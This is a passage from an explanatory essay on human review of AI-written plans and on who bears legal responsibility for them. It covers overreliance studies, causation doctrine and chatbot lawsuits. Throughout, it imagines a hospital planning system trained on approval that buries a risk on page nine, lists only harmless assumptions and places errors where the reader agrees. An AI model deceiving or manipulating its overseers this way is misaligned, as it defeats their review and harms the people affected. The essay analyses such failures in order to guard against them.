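| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. By the formula above, their trust carried almost no information about whether a plan was flawed, even though people in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the others.

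These figures make participants look somewhat worse than they were. The flaw in the credit card plan often did no damage, so most people who trusted it got what they wanted. The currency plan, however, never worked, because it put two transactions into one step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, so participants had the information they needed to spot the mistake.

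Reviewing a plan also cannot catch mistakes made in carrying it out. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When other participants could check each action as it happened, the success rate rose to 23%. Likewise, approving a good rota doesn't protect a director from a manager who enters the wrong shifts, unless someone checks again later.

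Letting people edit the plans helped less than He and colleagues had expected. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, so most people still missed the flaw. Editing also made correct plans worse. Among people who couldn't intervene later, the success rate for setting alarms fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan. Nor did editing make people's trust more accurate.

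He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. The plans had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". A hospital director knows far more about emergency departments than these participants knew about the assistant, and has more at stake than the five-pence bonus they earned for each good plan. The director's plan will also be longer and probably won't contain a mistake as simple as two transactions in one step.

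### Questions about a plan's assumptions

Researchers call it overreliance when a reader accepts a wrong AI output that they could have rejected. One way to reduce it is to make people answer a question before continuing. Designers call such an interruption a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied such questions using AI-written plans. They had 214 people each review the AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had added irrelevant steps. Participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether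 it identified the error.

Before giving feedback, some participants had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

People who answered questions about assumptions missed planted errors least often, and those who answered what-if questions missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. The paper's abstract calls the assumptions questions the most effective at reducing overreliance, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The what-if questions may have distracted people, and the assumptions questions may have had little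 effect.

A further analysis makes the result harder to interpret. It adjusts for the task and for participants' traits, such as open-mindedness, and estimates how often each group judged the AI's work correctly: 33% for questions about assumptions, 42% for both kinds, 52% for no questions and 58% for what-if questions. This is the reverse of the unadjusted order, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two as consistent.

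The adjusted analysis may have accidentally swapped right and wrong answers. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the unadjusted results show them doing worse. Swapping the answers back would resolve both contradictions and give the assumptions group the highest accuracy, at 67%. This is only a guess, and until someone confirms it, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the questions.

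Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how the questions might help. Without the questions, only four read the plan first, while five went straight to the draft. The questions prompted people to return to the plan, and often to the source material. One person realised that the plan put one stakeholder's perspective above another's, which the task hadn't called for. A director who asked what the hospital plan assumes about the night shift might make a similar discovery.

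Such questions will probably help less in the hospital, for two reasons. First, participants could see the effects of a plan's errors in the finished draft, but the director has to decide before the plan has any results. Second, GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the list of possible assumptions that participants chose from. A system with the goal of getting its plan accepted could list only harmless assumptions, so it would be better for a nurse or another system to write the list.

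### Giving reasons for a decision

Better evidence comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), an experiment that asked students in a university data science course to write down their reasons. The students wrote short study proposals, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to each. The researchers had instructed it to make four good suggestions and four bad ones. The bad ones were a made-up theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

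One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Accepted good suggestions | Accepted bad suggestions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 81% | 65% | 1.2 |
| Click and written reason | 86% | 41% | 2.1 |

Writing reasons made students more selective, not just more suspicious, since they accepted slightly more of the good suggestions, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Half of all the suggestions were bad. Bad suggestions made up about 45% of those students accepted with clicks alone and 32% of those they accepted with written reasons. If only one suggestion in ten had been bad, which is probably closer to ordinary use, the shares would have been about 8% and 5%.

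Asking students to decide on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help unless they also had to give reasons. Of those who only clicked, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a further group whose screen offered a single option to accept everything. A hospital that split a plan into 20 steps and asked the director to approve each one might gain very little unless the director also had to say why.

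The students' reasons were often poor. Many who accepted bad suggestions wrote something like "worth adding", and some pasted the same phrase several times. Students also rejected bad suggestions for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Of those who turned down the made-up theory, 24 said it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those 24 gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true.

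Students who rejected a false theory because it disagreed with them might well have accepted an equally false one that agreed. This matters for plans meant to win acceptance, because a system that knows what the director already believes could place its errors in claims that agree with those beliefs, where this kind of review would miss them.

Tao and colleagues note that the experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending longer on the decision, or from the hint that some suggestions deserve doubt. They also note that students who already know a subject may benefit most. Being asked for reasons gives someone who has read the literature on learning a chance to recognise a false theory, but it doesn't give the same chance to someone who has never heard of the real ones.

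### Knowing what an AI values

If readers can't see a hidden purpose in a plan, someone could tell them what the system tends to favour. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tried something like this with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote short texts, for example about a favourite food, while an AI offered to complete their sentences. Before they started, some saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important family, politics and religion were to it. The researchers made the chart by asking GPT-4o survey questions.

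The AI's words made up 24% of the final text in the group that saw only the chart before writing, compared with 36% in a group that saw no chart. Two other groups, which answered the survey themselves before seeing the AI's values, also had somewhat less AI writing in their texts, but these differences weren't significant. One of these groups saw its own answers beside the AI's, and the researchers had expected this comparison to work best.

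The study measured how much people used the AI, not whether they rejected the right suggestions. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so people may have used less of everything. If a similar warning led the director to refuse a fifth of the good plans and a fifth of the bad ones, the hospital would carry out fewer plans, but they would be no better on average.

A warning might be more useful if it stated what the system favours. A director who knows that a system gives most weight to waiting times has a reason to ask how its plan affects the nurses. Gao and colleagues didn't test this kind of warning. Writing one would also require knowing what the system really favours, and they chose the word "framing" because nobody has a settled way to measure an AI's values.

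### Rival plans, critics and trials

None of these four experiments gave readers a second plan or an independent critic, so the case for those remedies is still mostly theoretical. Models of competing advisers suggest that competing systems help most when their interests differ. But a rival plan could also help just by including something the first one left out. If one system proposes the new rota and another proposes paying the clinic to stay open until midnight, the director learns about the clinic option regardless of the first system's goals.

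A critic's value depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the reader. Suppose a reader and a critic each approve 86% of good plans and 41% of bad ones, as the students who wrote reasons did. If their mistakes are independent and the hospital carries out only plans that both approve, 74% of good plans and 17% of bad ones get through. The ratio of the good-plan rate to the bad-plan rate rises from 2.1 to 4.4. But if both miss exactly the same flaws, 41% of bad plans still get through and the critic adds nothing. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily overlook the same problem, such as how tired the nurses already are.

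Drexler is more hopeful about critics in his Future of Humanity Institute report. He argues that AI systems could examine the scope and effects of other systems' plans, even if both the proposers and the critics were far more capable than people. He thinks deceptive cooperation between them would need peculiar and fragile conditions. But the critics could fail without conspiring if they overlooked the same thing.

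Drexler also proposes using AI to predict what people would object to. Such a model could go through a 200-page plan and point the director to the paragraph about the night shift, which seems a good use of a reader's limited attention. But a system optimizing for approval could use the same predictions to choose which paragraph to move to page nine. The hospital would therefore be safer getting the model from a supplier that gains nothing when the director approves a plan.

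Giving readers more time is the simplest remedy, but there is little evidence about whether this works on its own. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the students who only clicked and accepted everything took a median of 53 seconds, compared with 121 seconds for the others in their group. They may have accepted everything because they were hurrying, or they may have hurried because they had already decided to accept everything. An extra minute would help only if they used it to check something.

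A trial can catch mistakes that no amount of reading would reveal. He et al. suggest having an assistant simulate its plan, so that the user can see both the plan and its results before deciding what to change. For the hospital, a simulation built by the system that wrote the plan would probably repeat its mistakes, including any assumption that few patients come at night. The hospital would do better to try the new rota for a month and have someone outside the project measure the waits, day and night. If the plan failed, the director could move the two nurses back. A trial is much less useful for a plan that the hospital can't reverse, such as selling the building next door. In that case, the director has to rely on what people can find out beforehand.

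## Whether a reader's free choice breaks the causal chain

If the director approves the plan and patients then wait half an hour longer at night, an old argument against blaming the adviser is that the director was free to refuse, so the longer wait is the director's doing. Lawyers call a choice like this an intervening act, a later voluntary act by another person that may stop a court from attributing an outcome to whoever acted first. They often say it breaks the chain of causation.

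A free choice that is said to break a causal chain leaves no gap in the course of events, as the legal philosopher Tony Honoré explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* (2001). Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the earlier act. Without the plan, the two nurses would still be working nights, so the plan helped to cause the longer wait even though the director's signature came in between. The encyclopedia's newer entry, *Causation in the Law*, calls this "cause in fact". A separate requirement, "proximate cause", limits how far responsibility extends, and the director's free choice may matter there. Theorists disagree about whether proximate cause concerns causation or is a policy about whom to hold liable.

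With advice, even the factual question can be hard to answer. Honoré points out that people weigh many reasons, so it may be impossible to show that someone would have decided differently without one of them. If the finance office and the afternoon staff had already asked the director to move nurses, the plan may have been one of three reasons that were enough only together.

### Hart and Honoré on voluntary acts

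The argument got its standard form in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by Honoré and H. L. A. Hart. Every event depends on many conditions, as a fire depends on oxygen as well as a match. According to the newer entry, Hart and Honoré count only free, informed human acts and abnormal coincidences as causes. Such an act causes an outcome only if no other free act or coincidence comes between them.

Suppose someone puts a bomb beside a prison wall to free inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. The fuse goes out after the bomber leaves, and a passing stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion. Under the usual rules, the bomber did not legally cause the guard's death, although the guard would have lived without the bomb.

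Hart and Honoré thought these rules followed common sense. In a passage that Steward (2014) quotes in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, they take "He did it" as the basic case of responsibility, such as pushing or breaking something. They treat causing a fire by carelessness as a longer-range version of this. A case where the harm also requires another person's intervention no longer resembles the basic one. Honoré adds that this limit on responsibility lets people regard their achievements as their own. Without it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible.

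In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds that experimental psychology supports Hart and Honoré's two main principles, abnormality and choice. This is good evidence about how people assign causes, but weaker evidence about who ought to pay or go to prison. The newer entry doubts that common opinion can decide who ought to.

Britain's highest court applied the idea to a man who supplied a drug that another man injected and died from. The court held that such a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter if the person who died was a fully informed and responsible adult (*R v Kennedy (No 2)*, WLR Daily, 2007).

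### Advice as a different kind of connection

In a passage that Glanville Williams quotes in *Finis for Novus Actus?* (1989), Hart and Honoré say that someone who instigates a crime "causes" another person to commit it only by using threats, lies or authority. They treat offering a bribe or giving disinterested advice as a different kind of connection to the crime, rather than a weaker form of causation. The other person acts in consequence of the offer or advice, but whoever made or gave it has not caused the act in the same sense.

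Advice has a separate category because it works through the other person's judgement. An honest hospital plan gives the director a reason to move two nurses, and the director decides whether the reason is good enough. If the plan falsely states that the wait at night will stay the same, it counts as a lie under Hart and Honoré's own distinction. The separate category therefore doesn't include every text that a person reads before acting. Williams thought it clearer to say that both kinds of instigator may cause the crime in fact, but that the law attributes it to the instigator's words only in the first kind of case.

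Even if a reader's free choice means that an adviser did not cause a crime, the adviser may still be guilty as an accomplice. Capps describes how the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish explained this in 1985. Another person's voluntary act stops the helper from counting as someone who committed the crime, so the law needs separate rules that make accomplices guilty of the main offender's crime.

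It is also a poor answer when the reader acts in good faith. The newer entry lists the conditions a later actor must usually meet to break the chain in English and American law. Two of them are having a motive the first actor didn't supply and being seriously at fault for the harm, usually by intending it or recklessly ignoring the danger. The stranger at the prison wall meets both, but a director who trusts the hospital plan meets neither, because the plan supplied the motive and the director didn't know about the night shift. The rule fits a reader who uses a plan for their own crime much better than one who follows bad advice.

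### Feinberg's objections

In his essay "Causing Voluntary Actions", the philosopher Joel Feinberg challenged the view that a person's free choice breaks the causal chain. He saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act, since people trigger each other's decisions all the time. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a law article that builds on his work, traces the view he challenged to the idea that only one person's will can control an act.

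He made ownership of an act a matter of degree. If a slight and ordinary stimulus is enough to make someone act, that person's own character mostly explains the act. If it took a very strong stimulus to make someone do what they would otherwise almost certainly have resisted, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied the stimulus, even though the person who acted still chose it.

Feinberg also proposed that the more expectable a reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not it is voluntary. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, a reaction can be expectable because people generally react that way or because the first actor has special information about this particular person. Someone who knowingly exploits another's weakness therefore can't escape responsibility by pointing out that little influence was needed.

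Suppose a system has studied ten years of the director's decisions and correctly predicts a 95% chance of approval if the night shift appears on page nine. The approval is then highly expectable, so on Feinberg's principle it does little to break the causal link between the plan and the longer wait. The reader's choice is therefore a weaker defence when a system can predict which text the reader is likely to approve.

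A possible objection is that people's responses to good advice are expectable too. If an engineer shows the director that the roof is about to collapse, the director will certainly evacuate the building, and it would be odd to say the decision is less the director's own because the evidence was so good. But Feinberg can attribute the evacuation to both of them without making the decision any less the director's, and most people would probably thank both.

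*Novus Actus and Beyond* applies Feinberg's approach to an English case, *Wallace*. A woman threw acid over her former partner while he slept, leaving him in constant pain with no hope of recovery. Many months later he asked Belgian doctors to end his life, which was legal there. His request was calm and considered, so it looks like a break in the causal chain under Hart and Honoré's formula. Feinberg's view clearly leaves the chain intact, because the man asked to die only because the attack had ruined his life. The trial judge thought there was no case for murder, but the Court of Appeal sent the question to a jury, which convicted the woman only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

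*Wallace* also shows a drawback of Feinberg's approach. Because the approach deals in degrees, it draws no clear line, and thoughtful people can apply it to the same facts and disagree. A company that sells planning software would have trouble predicting which of its customers' decisions a court would attribute to it.

Courts already depart from the simple rule in other cases. *Novus Actus and Beyond* gives the example of a police officer who fires at a suspect holding a hostage as a shield and kills the hostage. The officer can be liable for negligence without breaking the causal link between the suspect and the death, so both can be held responsible for it.

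### When the choice isn't free or informed

Even on Hart and Honoré's view, a reader's choice can fail to protect the adviser when someone deceived or coerced the reader, when the reader was incapable of making the decision, or when the reader was entitled to rely on the adviser.

The deceived director is the simplest case. If the plan hides the extra half hour at night, the director agrees to a different reorganisation from the one the hospital gets. The Court of Appeal used a similar comparison in *Field*, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* also discusses. A false friend encourages a weak swimmer to go out to sea by promising help that he doesn't intend to give if anything goes wrong. The swimmer knows about the water but not how dangerous the swim is.

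In *Field*, the defendant stood to inherit from an older man and spent months secretly drugging him to make him doubt his own mind. Field then encouraged the man to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping it would kill him, and the man died from the alcohol together with a sedative. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the trial judge told the jury that his choice to drink was uninformed unless he knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

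*Novus Actus and Beyond* accepts the result but not the reason given for it, because Field's hidden purpose didn't change what was in the glass. It argues that the better ground is the long campaign that wore down the victim's trust in himself and gave him reasons to drink. The case has since returned to the Court of Appeal, where the judges note in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) that the related problem of sexual consent obtained by deception is not new. The oldest case put to them was from 1957.

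The disagreement about *Field* matters for plans with a hidden purpose. Suppose every number in the hospital plan is right and the night shift is on page one, but the system chose the plan to increase sales of its maker's scheduling software. On the trial judge's reasoning, the director's ignorance of that purpose could make the approval uninformed. On the article's reasoning, the purpose alone wouldn't, and a court would have to look at how the system pursued it. The article's view seems better for plans. A director who has all the facts about the rota can judge it, whatever the purpose behind it, though a director who knew about the sales motive might have checked those facts more carefully.

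Coercion is less likely to come from the plan itself, because a system that only writes plans has little to threaten a director with, except refusing to write another. But the hospital's board could tell the director to follow the system's plans or resign. The director's approval would then be weak evidence of the director's own judgement, and responsibility would shift towards the board, not the software.

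Hospital directors rarely lack the capacity to make decisions, but patients often do. If the same hospital used an AI system to write discharge plans, some readers would be children, and others would be confused by fever or medication. The developer couldn't treat these readers' acceptance of a plan as a responsible adult's decision, because anyone who supplies plans to a hospital knows that such people will read them.

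Manipulation weakens the argument that the reader chose freely. Take the earlier example of a plan that 20% of readers follow if it includes its risks and 95% follow if it omits them. Assume that everyone who would follow the full version would also follow the trimmed one. Then of every 100 readers, 95 accept the trimmed plan, and 75 of them do so only because of the omission. The developer could point to 95 voluntary decisions, but about four out of five of those readers lacked a fact that would have changed their answer. The other 20 would have gone ahead anyway, though the signed forms don't show which readers they are.

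The argument from free choice requires the reader's choice to be informed and free. Successful manipulation makes it less so, while a failed attempt leaves the reader's judgement intact but no plan goes ahead. The argument is therefore weakest as a defence of the systems that are best at steering people. It is much stronger when the plan is honest and the reader understood and accepted its drawbacks, even though the patients wait just as long.

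### A murder manual and a bank reference

In the American case *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a reader's free choice did not end a claim against a publisher. A hired killer had used Paladin's book *Hit Man*, and his victims' relatives sued the company for aiding and abetting. Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* recounts that Paladin formally accepted that it intended the book to train professional murderers. Its only defense was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gave it an absolute right to publish such instructions.

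The trial judge agreed with Paladin, but the Fourth Circuit reversed the decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997). As MTSU's *Hit Man Manual* explains, the court distinguished abstract teaching that violence is justified, which the First Amendment protects, from preparing people to commit it. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a jury trial. Paladin withdrew the book.

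The killer's act was highly deliberate and well informed. That didn't protect the publisher, because the relatives argued that it had aided him, not that the book made him kill. Aiding someone is a separate ground of liability, and it presupposes that the person aided acts voluntarily. But the case is a narrow precedent because of Paladin's admission about its intentions. Few companies would admit anything similar about a chatbot, and a general-purpose system has no single intended reader.

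*Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963, is closer to the hospital plan because nobody meant any harm. An advertising agency asked whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The agency relied on it and lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The judges held that someone who takes on responsibility for advice and gives it carelessly can owe damages to a person who reasonably relies on it.

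The agency decided for itself to do business with the client, but that decision didn't break the causal chain, because people ask for references in order to rely on them. Similarly, a company that sells expert plans to hospitals can hardly call it unexpected when a director relies on forecasts that are so hard to check.

The bank still won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A planning company could print a similar disclaimer on every page. Depending on the contract and local law, it might change who pays when a plan goes wrong, but it wouldn't help the director notice a bad forecast.

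### Lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have not settled how to classify what a chatbot writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided how the boy's own act should affect liability.

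*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old brought in California later that year, also combines claims of defective design and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility for the boy's death and blamed, among other things, his misuse of ChatGPT. That is a version of the argument from the user's choice, which is harder to make about a child in distress than about a fully informed adult. Under product law, makers are also often expected to guard against misuse they can foresee.

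*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a similar suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the system's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The families' position is easier to defend if the user was too young or too ill to make a free choice.

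Plaintiffs have the hardest case when the user deliberately harmed someone else. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a widow alleged that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to throw out the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her response that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct. The gunman resembles both the stranger who relights the fuse and the reader of *Hit Man*, but OpenAI, unlike that book's publisher, has not admitted that it meant to train him.

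A lawsuit over the death of a patient with epilepsy is the closest case to the hospital plan. Her parents say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they argue the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Their argument treats the output as professional conduct instead of speech or a faulty product. If she followed the schedule because she trusted it, her choice was part of how the advice did harm. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor similarly alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

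Defamation, which is harming someone's reputation with a false statement, avoids most of the difficulty about users' choices because readers only have to believe the statement for the harm to occur. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to end a case over false statements its AI made about the activist Robby Starbuck. The ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable.

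### Who answers for the plan

All of these plaintiffs are suing companies. Honoré notes that in modern law only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible, although animals, vehicles and fires can cause harm. An owner may have to pay for a dog's bite because the law makes the owner bear that risk, but the dog is not liable. A court could likewise find that a planning system's text caused a longer wait at night without treating the system as a responsible agent. It could also deny that software is responsible for anything and still order the developer to pay.

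Several parties may share responsibility for the hospital plan. The developer may have trained the system on directors' approval after tests showed that this led it to bury the drawbacks. The hospital, which deployed the system, may have removed the box for night-time waits from its standard form. The director may have signed without reading page nine. Signing carelessly can make the director partly responsible without excusing the developer or the hospital.

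But there may be no person who meant to hide the night shift. Lawyers sometimes say that no intended harm is too remote, and a system that chose page nine to win approval may look as if it intended harm. The developer, though, may have intended only to sell a popular product. Deliberate deceit would then be hard to prove, because the selection happened inside a network that can't be a defendant. Negligence and defective design are more promising claims because they depend on what the developer should have foreseen and prevented, not on whether anyone planned the deception.
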